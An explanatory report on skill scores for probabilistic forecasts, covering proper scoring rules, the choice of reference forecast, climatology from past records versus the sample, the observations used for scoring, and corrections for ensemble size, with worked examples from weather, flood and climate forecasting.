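# Skill scores for probabilistic forecasts: what a comparison with a reference forecast can and cannot show

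## What is a skill score, and how is it calculated?

A skill score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts relative to that of a reference forecast, usually a simple one that takes no expertise to make. It is 1 if the forecasts were perfect, 0 if they were exactly as accurate as the reference, and negative if they were less accurate. Skill scores are most common in forecasting weather and other physical systems, though Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, also found them in macroeconomics, medicine, baseball and football.

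Skill scores use a reference forecast because some things are much easier to forecast than others. In 1884, for example, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. His 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States were based on two or three months of maps, and 96.6% of them were right. Within two months, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who said "no tornado" every time, without studying any weather records, would have been right 98.2% of the time. That person would have made 51 errors, compared with Finley's 95. Gilbert objected that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although tornadoes are very rare.

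Finley's forecasts were yes or no, so anyone could count the errors. Counting errors doesn't work for probabilities, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains.

### Scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of rain or a full distribution for tomorrow's temperature. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the actual outcome into a number. In this report the number is a penalty, so lower is better. Some papers use rewards instead, which only changes the signs.

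For an event that either happens or does not, let p be the forecast probability and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The mean of these scores over many forecasts is also called the Brier score.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

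−log p(y)

For a continuous quantity, p(y) is the probability density at the outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and meteorologists call it ignorance. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.32 bits, one who gave it 0.01 receives 6.6 bits, and one who gave it zero receives an infinite penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

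Temperature or rainfall calls for a score that takes in a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y was x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared term is just the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 degrees and 14 degrees a probability of one half each, and the temperature turns out to be 10. Between 10 and 14 the forecast's cumulative probability is 0.5 and the outcome's is 1. The squared gap is therefore 0.25 over a stretch of four degrees, and the CRPS is 1 degree. A forecaster who had named 12 degrees with certainty would have scored 2 degrees, because the CRPS of a forecast with no spread is its absolute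 error.

Plenty of other penalties look reasonable, and some of them are traps. The property that separates the two groups is propriety. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of someone who reports the distribution P when the outcome follows the distribution Q. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, if

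S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Forecasters who believe Q then expect their lowest penalty from reporting Q. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not contain p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, as is the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean.

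If the penalty is the absolute error |p − y| instead of the squared error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from honestly reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from reporting 1. Any forecaster who believes the probability is above one half minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1.

It is tempting to think of propriety as a device for keeping people honest, in which case it would hardly matter for a computer model, which has no motive to shade its output. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that it matters anyway. An improper rule can rank some other forecast above q even when the outcomes really are draws from q. Anyone who used such a rule to choose between models, or to tune one, could end up with the wrong model, and no amount of data would help.­

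Many forecasts are single numbers, and for these the forecaster first needs to know which number to give. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, speak of a directive, such as "report the mean of your distribution". A scoring function is consistent with a directive if following the directive minimises the expected penalty. Squared error is consistent for the mean. For a quantile, meaning the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability τ, the usual choice is the quantile score. If the forecast is x and the outcome is y, the penalty is

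τ(y − x) if y ≥ x
(1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x

A forecaster who gives 20 mm as the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's rainfall receives a penalty of 9 if 30 mm falls and 1 if 10 mm falls. The penalty per millimetre is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast has a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, which is the 0.9 quantile. At τ = 0.5 the two penalties per millimetre are equal, the score is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median.

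### From average score to skill score

A single forecast proves very little, so evaluators average the penalties over many cases, but the average still has the problem that Gilbert noticed. Suppose a forecaster always states the long-run frequency of the event, π, a reference forecast known as climatology or the base rate. Setting p = q = π in the formula above gives its expected Brier score, π(1 − π). That is 0.24 for rain that falls on 40% of days, and 0.018 for tornadoes at the rate in Finley's data, 51 in 2,803. A Brier score of 0.02 would therefore be excellent for rain but slightly worse than climatology for tornadoes. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, contains a similar warning that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill.

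Skill scores are an attempt to deal with this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general form, in which each S is an average over the same cases:

skill score = (S_forecast − S_reference) / (S_perfect − S_reference)

The numerator is the change in score from the reference to the forecast. The denominator is the change in score from the reference to a perfect forecast, which puts all the probability on what happened. Because both changes are measured from the reference, the formula works for both penalties and rewards. Doubling every penalty also leaves the skill score unchanged.

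With the Brier score, the CRPS and the quantile score, a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero. The formula then shrinks to

skill score = 1 − S_forecast / S_reference

A skill score of 0.25 means that the forecast's average penalty was a quarter smaller than the reference's. A score of 0 means that the two penalties were equal. The maximum is 1, which requires a penalty of zero and is seldom possible because even the best-informed forecasters are usually uncertain about the future. The score has no lower limit, and a forecast with three times the reference's penalty scores −2. If the penalty is the number of errors, Finley's tornado forecasts had 95, while the reference forecast of "never a tornado" had 51, so his skill score is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

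The skill score formula works with the logarithmic score for yes-or-no events and other categories, where a perfect forecast scores 0. It fails for continuous quantities, because a forecaster can make the density at a point as high as they like by narrowing the distribution around it. The score then has no best value, and the denominator of the formula is infinite. For this reason, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, rule out skill scores for the logarithmic score of densities. The score difference, S_reference − S_forecast, can still be used because it involves no division.

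### A worked example

A forecaster gives probabilities for five events, and the reference is a constant forecast of 0.4.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast's penalty | Reference's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | | 0.158 | 0.280 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.158/0.280, or about 0.44, and the score difference is 0.122. Most of the forecaster's penalty comes from the fifth event, which happened after the forecaster gave it a probability of 0.2.

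Suppose a second, more cautious forecaster gave the same five events 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean penalty is 0.150 and the skill score 0.46, so the second forecaster is narrowly ahead on both. This agreement is no accident. For any two forecasters A and B who face the same cases and the same reference,

skill of A − skill of B = (S_B − S_A) / S_reference

The denominator is positive, so A has the higher skill score exactly when A has the lower average Brier score. Ranking forecasters from best to worst therefore gives the same order with either score.

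The ranking of the two forecasters also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.480 and the second's is 0.486, which reverses the order. Both rules are strictly proper, which guarantees that the correct distribution has the best expected score. But as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

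If a skill score never changes how forecasts rank on the same cases, it must be useful there because of its scale. Pohle and colleagues argue that an average CRPS of 1.3 degrees, or a difference of 0.2, is hard to judge on its own, whereas a percentage improvement over a known benchmark is easier to understand. They give the example of a 10% improvement over a simple benchmark, which might persuade someone to adopt a new method, while a 1% improvement might not be worth the effort. Wheatcroft, however, doubts that the percentage has a useful meaning.

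When forecasters are scored on different cases, ranking them by skill score can give a different order from ranking them by average score. Atmospheric scientists originally wanted skill scores for such comparisons. Suppose one forecaster predicts fog, with a Brier score of 0.05 against 0.06 for climatology, and another predicts rain, with 0.18 against 0.24. The fog forecaster has a much lower average penalty, but the rain forecaster has the higher skill score, 0.25 against 0.17. Gneiting and Raftery describe the problem as separating how predictable the weather was from how well the forecaster did, and they regard average scores as directly comparable only over exactly the same situations. Dividing by the reference's penalty roughly corrects for predictability, but only to the extent that this penalty reflects how hard the cases were.

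### Expected scores and sample averages

Propriety is defined in terms of the expected score, which is the mean penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An evaluator has only the average penalty over the outcomes that occurred. The two are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

If the first forecaster's probabilities in the five-event example were exactly correct, the expected penalty for each event would be p(1 − p), with a mean of 0.142 over the five events. The constant forecast of 0.4 would have a mean expected penalty of 0.252. The skill score from these expected values would be 0.44, which happens to match the score from the sample. But the fifth event had a four-in-five chance of not occurring. If it had not occurred, the forecaster's average penalty would have dropped to 0.038 and the reference's to 0.240, and the skill score would have risen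 to 0.84 with no change in the forecasts or their quality.

Pohle and colleagues therefore treat a sample's skill score as an estimate of the skill score that the expected values would give. Under fairly general conditions, the estimate approaches that score as the number of cases grows, but five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Where skill scores came from

Subtracting what an unskilled forecaster would achieve dates back to the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. Gilbert calculated that random guessing, at Finley's rate of tornado warnings, would have scored about 1.8 hits. He subtracted these from Finley's 28 hits, adjusted the denominator to match, and got a "ratio of success" of 0.216. He also called the surplus of hits a product of skill, which may be the first use of the word in this sense. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied the same correction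 to the percentage of correct forecasts, counting both tornado and no-tornado forecasts, and got 0.355. This is the general skill score formula with random guessing as the reference, although Doolittle, according to Murphy, claimed no scientific value for it. The same forecasts score −0.86 if the reference is never to forecast a tornado.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau later proposed the squared penalty for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He wanted a way to check forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". His version adds up the squared errors for every category, rain and no rain alike, so for two categories it is double the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 0.3, the share of the ten occasions on which it rained, scored 0.42. Brier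 reported both numbers but did not calculate a skill score from them. Subtracting their ratio from 1 gives a skill score of 0.55, which is the same under the modern version because the doubling cancels out.

By 1973, standardised versions of Brier's score were in use as measures of skill. Murphy's *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, published that year, examined two of them and found that, once standardised, the score was no longer proper. Wheatcroft traces the general formula to a 1985 paper by Murphy and Daan, and notes that skill scores were first used to compare single-number forecasts and later applied to probabilistic ones.

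Weather centres, including the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the UK Met Office, now use skill scores as headline measures. ECMWF produces probabilistic forecasts from an ensemble, a set of model runs whose spread expresses the uncertainty. One of its two primary headline scores is the lead time at which the CRPS skill score of these forecasts falls to 25%, for temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level (roughly 1.5 km up) over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. For 24-hour rain and snowfall, the threshold is 10%. ECMWF can then measure progress in extra days or hours of useful forecast rather than as a change in the percentage. In its 2025 evaluation report, it still used a set of headline scores to track its skill over the years.

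## Which reference forecast should be used, and how much does the choice matter?

The same forecasts can look good against one reference and poor against another. *Mind the Baseline* compares ten reference forecasts using data from the COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many research teams. For influenza, the share of models that beat the reference ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the reference. The ranking of the models also changed, which can't happen if all the models forecast the same cases and the evaluators divide each model's score by a single reference score. Presumably some teams skipped weeks or places, or the evaluators averaged many separate ratios.

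### The usual references

| Reference | What it predicts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | The long-run frequency or distribution | Does the forecaster know more than the historical record shows? |
| Persistence | The latest value continues | Can the forecaster see changes coming? |
| Seasonal repeat | The value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same week last year | Does the forecaster know more than the calendar and last year's figures? |
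| Random forecast | A random draw from past outcomes | Is the forecaster doing better than guesswork? |
| Older operational system | Whatever a frozen earlier version predicts | Has the system improved? |
| Competing model | Whatever the rival predicts | Which of the two should people use? |

Climatology can mean several different forecasts. *WeatherBench* (2020), a collection of data and scores for testing machine-learning weather models, has two versions: a single average over 1979–2016 and a separate average for each of the 52 calendar weeks. For temperature at the 850 hPa level, the single average has a root-mean-square error of 5.51 degrees and the weekly average 3.50 degrees. The weekly average therefore has a skill score of 36% against the single average, although it contains no information about the current weather. Skill measured against the single average includes credit for accounting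 for the time of year.

Persistence, the forecast that "tomorrow will be like today", is a natural reference for an expensive weather model. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, asks whether such a model adds significant skill to it. A probabilistic version of persistence also needs some spread. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's reference, described in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, takes its median from the latest weekly number of deaths and its spread from past week-to-week changes. US influenza forecasters use the same kind of reference, and it can be hard to beat. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat it in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

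A seasonal repeat suits quantities with a strong cycle, such as electricity demand, where last Monday's demand may predict next Monday's better than Sunday's does. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, part of a leaderboard for AI models that forecast time series, treats the seasonal repeat as a minimum standard. A model that performs worse than this baseline probably has the wrong settings or faulty data.

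Random forecasts are much easier to beat. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and someone forecasts rain with certainty on a random 40% of days and no rain on the others. These forecasts are wrong 48% of the time, so their Brier score is 0.48. Someone who knows nothing else about the weather can state a 40% chance every day and score 0.24, which is 50% skill against the random forecasts.

An older forecasting system is useful as a reference because some years are easier to forecast than others. ECMWF's scores were unusually high in the winters of 2009/10 and 2010/11, which could have meant better forecasts or more predictable weather. To separate the two, ECMWF reruns past forecasts with a fixed version of its system, ERA-Interim. If the fixed version also does unusually well in a given winter, the weather was probably easier to predict.

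A comparison with a competing forecast matters most to someone who has to choose between the two. The competing forecast may come from a cheaper model, last year's contest winner or, for world events, a prediction market or a crowd of human forecasters.

### The most accurate simple forecast

With so many candidates, a forecaster could pick the one that is easiest to beat. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, describes a general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. With a weaker reference, the measured skill includes some that a more accurate naive method would also have. But Murphy pointed out that most evaluators who accepted this principle were not following it, because they used climatology or persistence when a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either.

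The argument depends on the correlation r between the latest value and the value to be forecast. Suppose that a quantity varies around a stable mean μ with variance s². Let x be the latest value and y the later one. The expected squared errors are

climatology, which forecasts μ: s²
persistence, which forecasts x: s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)
a mixture, which forecasts μ + k(x − μ): s²(1 − 2kr + k²)

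The mixture's error is smallest when k = r, and it then equals s²(1 − r²). If the mean temperature is 10 degrees, today's is 16 and r is 0.5, the best mixture gives a forecast of 13 degrees.

Persistence is more accurate than climatology when r is above 0.5. The best mixture matches climatology when r is 0 and persistence when r is 1, and it beats both everywhere in between. In units of s², the errors are:

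| r | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture | Mixture's skill against the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0975 | 2.5% |

The mixture makes the most difference at r = 0.5. There, a forecast with an error of 0.8s² has 20% skill against both climatology and persistence, but its skill against the mixture is 1 − 0.8/0.75, or about −7%. An evaluator using either of the usual references would report positive skill, although a simple calculation from the latest observation would have given a better forecast.

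The same arithmetic works for the Brier score, which is also a squared error. If it rains on 40% of days and the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, the best mixture of climatology and persistence gives a 70% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Its expected Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.24 for either one alone.

The correlation between a persistence forecast and the outcome usually falls with lead time, so the better simple reference depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. In *WeatherBench*, persistence is more accurate than weekly climatology one day ahead but less accurate two days ahead. When the correlation is zero, the mean squared error of persistence is twice that of climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the same result as a factor of √2 in the root-mean-square error, and counts a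 forecast as useful only if it beats both references.

The choice of reference also affects how far ahead a model seems useful. *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's relative forecast limit as the lead time at which its skill score reaches zero. A reference that is harder to beat shortens that limit, even if the model stays the same.

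Murphy complained in 1992 that the facts about the mixture had been in the literature for about thirty years with little or no effect on practice. Solar forecasters have since taken up the idea. *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) compared the three references at 32 sites over a year and recommended the mixture. The mixture is also easy to produce. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) shows that it amounts to a first-order autoregression, a standard statistical model that predicts each value from an earlier one, and that it needs no training phase.

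When the reference is persistence, either alone or in a mixture, a model's skill score can change even if its error does not. Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, studied the UK Met Office's forecasts of rain, cloud and visibility for 2006. She found persistence a harder test than random forecasts, but warned that its own accuracy can vary a lot. Suppose a model's squared error is 0.3s² in two successive winters, while the correlation between successive days falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because the weather is more changeable. The model's skill against persistence doubles from 25% to 50%, and its skill against the mixture rises from 17% to 41%. Its skill against climatology stays at 70%. Some of the increase may be deserved, since changeable weather is harder to forecast, but a reader could easily mistake it for an improvement in the model.

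The toughest reference may also be more elaborate than a weighted average. *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* (Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues, 2015) used the CRPS and forecasts from one to ten days ahead to test 23 references for the European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts river flows across the continent. The toughest reference overall assumed that the latest observed rainfall and temperature would continue, and fed them into the same hydrological model that the flood system uses. Because the model was the same, comparing the system's forecasts with this reference isolated the value of the weather forecasts. The system's existing reference, long-term average river flow, was very easy to beat and produced a lot of what the researchers call "naïve skill".

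No single reference was best in every case. When they analysed each season separately, the reference based on weather observations from the same calendar date in the past 20 years was the hardest to beat, while simpler weather-based references were particularly useful for high flows. They recommended routinely using three references, which was far from normal practice. In their survey of 120 papers on ensemble river forecasting, 31% used climatology, 8% used persistence and 14% used another model. Most of the others relied on visual comparison or had no explicit benchmark.

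### Climatology from the past or from the sample

An evaluator who chooses climatology as the reference still has to choose which data to take it from. Prior climatology comes from records that predate the forecasts. Sample climatology is the frequency of the event among the cases being scored. Brier's constant forecast of 0.3 in 1950 was sample climatology.

If the event happened in a share f of the cases, a constant forecast c has an average Brier score of

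f(1 − f) + (c − f)²

A constant forecast c has its lowest Brier score when c = f, the event's frequency in the sample, so sample climatology is the hardest constant forecast to beat. Suppose the event happened in 30% of cases, its frequency in older records was 20%, and the forecaster's Brier score was 0.20.

| Reference | Constant forecast | Its Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
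| Sample climatology | 0.3 | 0.21 | 4.8% |
| Prior climatology | 0.2 | 0.22 | 9.1% |

A difference of 0.01 in the reference's penalty nearly doubles the skill score. Small changes like this matter a great deal when forecasts are only slightly better than the reference.

Prior climatology is a fairer reference than sample climatology, because somebody could have issued it as a forecast. Nobody knew in advance that the frequency would be 30%, so sample climatology has the benefit of hindsight. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), which evaluates forecasts of solar radiation, notes that sample climatology is perfectly calibrated by definition. Real forecasters have no such guarantee. If they realised that the event was becoming more common, a comparison with sample climatology withholds the credit they deserve, and it can also reward hedging.

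Sample climatology has the advantage of hindsight because it is calculated from the outcomes being forecast, and this advantage is largest in small samples. For n independent cases with the same true probability π, its expected Brier score is π(1 − π)(1 − 1/n), while always forecasting π gives an expected score of π(1 − π). With ten cases, the expected score from forecasting π is 11% higher (worse) than the reference's, even though no forecast made without knowing the outcomes could be expected to do better than π. With 1,000 cases, the difference is 0.1%.

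Some familiar statistics have this kind of reference built in. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which hydrologists use to evaluate models of river flow, is a skill score against the mean observed flow, as Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026) note in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics*. In machine learning, R² on a test set is a skill score against the mean of that test set. A constant forecast based on the training data can't score above zero and often scores below it, as *Interpretable ensemble remaining useful life prediction enables dynamic maintenance scheduling* points out for predictions of when aircraft engines will wear out.

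Prior climatology can be abused in a different way, because an evaluator can take it from an outdated or unsuitable period. If the event's frequency in the example's old records had been 5% instead of 20%, the reference's Brier score would have been 0.2725 and the forecaster's skill 27%. Much of that skill would come from knowing that the old records were a poor guide. The best protection is to choose a sensible period before the forecasts begin.

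### One headline reference and two others

Choosing a reference for climate models is hard, because one that assumes an unchanging climate is easy to beat when the world is warming. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) sets up a benchmark for physical and AI models and holds back observations since 2015 for testing. It uses a version of the CRPS that doesn't penalize ensembles for being small.

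For each variable, their main reference is the median CRPS of the existing models in CMIP6, an international climate-model comparison whose historical simulations end in 2014. When they score one of these models, they leave it out of the median so that it is not compared with itself. They decided against pooling all the models' runs into one ensemble. The models differ from one another, so the pooled ensemble would be too spread out, and almost any submission centred on the observations would beat it.

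A headline score of 0 therefore means that a submission did as well as the median climate model. A developer can use this to see how a new model compares with the existing ones, but it leaves open whether the existing ones are any good. So Watson-Parris and colleagues show two other baselines on the same scale. One is climatology, which repeats the monthly averages for 1985–2014 and serves as a no-skill floor. The other, called pattern scaling, multiplies a global temperature path from a very simple climate model by a fixed map of regional changes. They regard pattern scaling as the simplest defensible substitute for a full climate model.

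For global surface temperature, climatology scores about −1.5 to −1.8 against the median model, and pattern scaling scores about +0.3 to +0.4. From these numbers one can work out how the median model would score if either baseline were the reference:

| Reference | Median climate model's skill |
|---|---|
| Median climate model | 0% |
| Climatology | 60% to 64% |
| Pattern scaling | −43% to −67% |

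Either comparison alone would give a somewhat misleading impression of the median model, which looks impressive against climatology but not worth its computing time against pattern scaling. Climatology does badly because it predicts no warming. The simple model behind pattern scaling has an advantage because it was calibrated to observed temperatures up to 2014, and the test for air temperature covers only eight annual values, from 2015 to 2022.

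### The observations used for scoring

A skill score also depends on the observations. Evaluators should at least use the same observations for the forecast and the reference. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, and Wesselkamp and colleagues' work on forecast limits both include this requirement.

The quality of the observations also affects the skill score. Suppose the mean squared errors are 0.8 for the forecast and 1.0 for the reference, which gives a skill score of 20%. Independent measurement noise with a variance of 0.2 would raise the errors to 1.0 and 1.2, and the skill score would fall to 17% even though the difference between the errors would still be 0.2.

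Sometimes the "observations" come partly from a model. Many points on European rivers have no gauge, so Pappenberger and colleagues mostly scored flood forecasts against flows that their hydrological model had simulated from observed weather. This gave them data for the whole continent, but the scores reflected only errors in the weather forecasts, not those in the hydrological model.

Weather forecasters face a similar problem. They often score forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid. Conventional systems produce it by combining observations with a short-range forecast. Weather centres commonly use their own analyses, but Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) show in *HealDA* that this can be misleading for AI models.

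HealDA is an AI system that turns satellite readings and other observations directly into an analysis, which other AI models can use as the starting point for their forecasts. For humidity and some other variables, its analyses are smoother than ERA5, ECMWF's detailed reconstruction of past weather, and smooth fields are easier to predict. In the extreme case, if both the analysis and the forecast were just the climatological average, the forecast would have a perfect CRPS of 0 against the analysis even though it was useless.

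To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues scored three sets of forecasts against both ERA5 and HealDA's analyses. One set was ECMWF's ensemble. The other two came from an AI model, FourCastNet 3, started from ERA5 in one set and from HealDA's analyses in the other. For humidity at 700 hPa, all three scored better against HealDA's analyses, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. With a 24-hour gain, a three-day forecast scored against HealDA's analyses would do about as well as a two-day forecast scored against ERA5. Gupta and colleagues equate a gain of that size with about a decade of traditional model development. For 500 hPa geopotential, a measure of large-scale pressure patterns, HealDA's analyses are not smoother than ERA5, and the scores hardly changed or got slightly worse.

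Scoring each forecast against its own analysis can reverse a comparison. Gupta and colleagues started FourCastNet 3 from HealDA's analyses and from ERA5. When they scored both versions against ERA5, the HealDA version had a higher (worse) CRPS for most variables. When they scored each version against the analysis it had started from, the HealDA version appeared up to about 20% better for some temperature and humidity forecasts high in the atmosphere.

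Using ERA5 as the standard also gives an advantage to forecasts that start from it, for about the first two days, because the evaluator is comparing them with the data they started from. Even so, using it for every system avoids rewarding whichever one has the blurriest analysis. Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing systems against the same fixed standard, one that does not come from machine learning, such as ERA5, a conventional weather centre's analysis or direct observations.

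## Does a score of zero or below mean that a forecast has no skill?

With climatology as the reference, a skill score of zero or below means that the forecasts were no more accurate than always forecasting the base rate. They may still have contained useful information, even if the score was negative. Forecasts with no information can have very different scores, most of them negative.

### Forecasts with no information

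Suppose an event has a long-run frequency of π and a forecaster gives it the same probability, p, every time. The expected Brier score exceeds climatology's, π(1 − π), by (p − π)², so the skill score from the expected values is

−(p − π)² / (π(1 − π))

Where rain falls on 20% of days, climatology's constant forecast of 20% has a skill score of zero. A constant forecast of 30% scores about −6%, one of 0% scores −25%, and one of 50% scores −56%. None of these four forecasts indicates which days will be wet.

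Forecasts that vary at random lose even more. If they have a mean of m and a variance of v, and no connection with the outcomes, their expected Brier score is

π(1 − π) + (m − π)² + v

Many forecast probabilities come from counting ensemble members. If three of ten model runs produce rain, the forecast is 30%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, treat an ensemble with no information as M independent random draws, each with the same chance of predicting the event. If that chance is π, the share of members predicting the event has mean π and variance π(1 − π)/M. The expected Brier score is then π(1 − π)(1 + 1/M), and the skill score is −1/M.

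A random ensemble therefore has an expected skill score of −10% with ten members and −2% with fifty. *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) points out that climatology is the forecast that an infinite number of random members would give. The usual skill score for a ten-member random ensemble thus compares ten draws with infinitely many.

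The penalty also applies to ensembles that contain information. Suppose the chance of a wet season is 60% in half of all years and 40% in the rest, and a climate model can distinguish the two kinds of year. Forecasting these probabilities exactly would give an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for climatology, and a skill score of 4%. But if each member of a ten-member ensemble predicts a wet season with the correct probability, sampling error adds 0.24/10 to the expected Brier score, which raises it to 0.264 and lowers the skill score to −5.6%. The ensemble would need more than 24 members to score above zero.

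### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasts can also score below zero because they are overconfident. Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, gives an example with ten years of rainfall forecasts. For five of the years, the forecast was an 80% chance of above-median rain, which fell in three of them. For the other five it was 20%, and above-median rain fell in two. The forecasts correctly separated the years with a higher chance of rain from those with a lower one. But their Brier score was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, so their skill score was −12%. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would have had a skill score of +4%, although they contain no more information about which years would be wet.

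Mason argues that it would be a mistake to reject the original forecasts as useless. This mistake is easy to make with seasonal forecasts, which tend to be overconfident and only weakly informative. In 2004 he had proposed a different reference, which depends on the forecasts themselves, so that uninformative forecasts would no longer have negative expected scores.

One could build such a reference by shuffling the ten probabilities at random among the ten years. The shuffled forecasts are just as bold as the originals but have no connection with the rainfall. Their expected Brier score is 0.34, and the original forecasts have a skill score of 18% against them. Jolliffe and Stephenson write in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the drawback of Mason's approach is that a positive score no longer necessarily implies skill. In this example, a forecast of 50%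 every year would still have had a lower Brier score than the original forecasts.

### Corrections for ensemble size

Another approach leaves climatology as the reference but gives it the same sampling error as the ensemble. In 2005 Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues, in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts*, did this for the ranked probability skill score, which extends the Brier skill score to several ordered categories, such as dry, normal and wet. They simulated random ensembles of the same size as the one they were testing and used their score as the reference. Weigel (2007), in *The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores*, instead added a correction directly to climatology's penalty. The correction turns out to be simply 1/M of that penalty:

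debiased skill score = 1 − S_ensemble / ((1 + 1/M) × S_climatology)

A random ensemble now has an expected skill of zero, whatever its size. The score of the informative ten-member ensemble above rises from −5.6% to 4%, the same as it would be with infinitely many members.

This agreement depends on the ensemble being well calibrated. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, proved that the debiased score then gives an unbiased estimate of the infinite-ensemble score. He also ran a million simulations for each of several badly calibrated systems. The debiased score was too high for overconfident ensembles, and for very overconfident ones it was further from the infinite-ensemble score than the uncorrected score was. The members of such an ensemble are too similar, so adding more would improve the score less than the formula assumes.

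Ferro and colleagues give a correction that uses the disagreement among the members, so it doesn't require good calibration and also works for overconfident ensembles. If a share p of the M members predict the event, the correction subtracts p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from that forecast's Brier score. The ensemble needs at least two members, and they have to be interchangeable, so that their numbering makes no difference.

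The table compares the two corrections for ten-member ensembles. In both columns, the event has a 60% chance in half the cases and a 40% chance in the rest. Each member of the calibrated ensemble predicts the event with those same chances, while each member of the overconfident ensemble has a 90% chance of predicting it in the first half of the cases and a 10% chance in the rest.

| Expected skill score | Calibrated ensemble | Overconfident ensemble |
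|---|---|---|
| Ten members as issued | −5.6% | −35.6% |
| Debiased score | 4.0% | −23.3% |
| Ferro and colleagues' correction | 4.0% | −32.0% |
| Infinitely many members | 4.0% | −32.0% |

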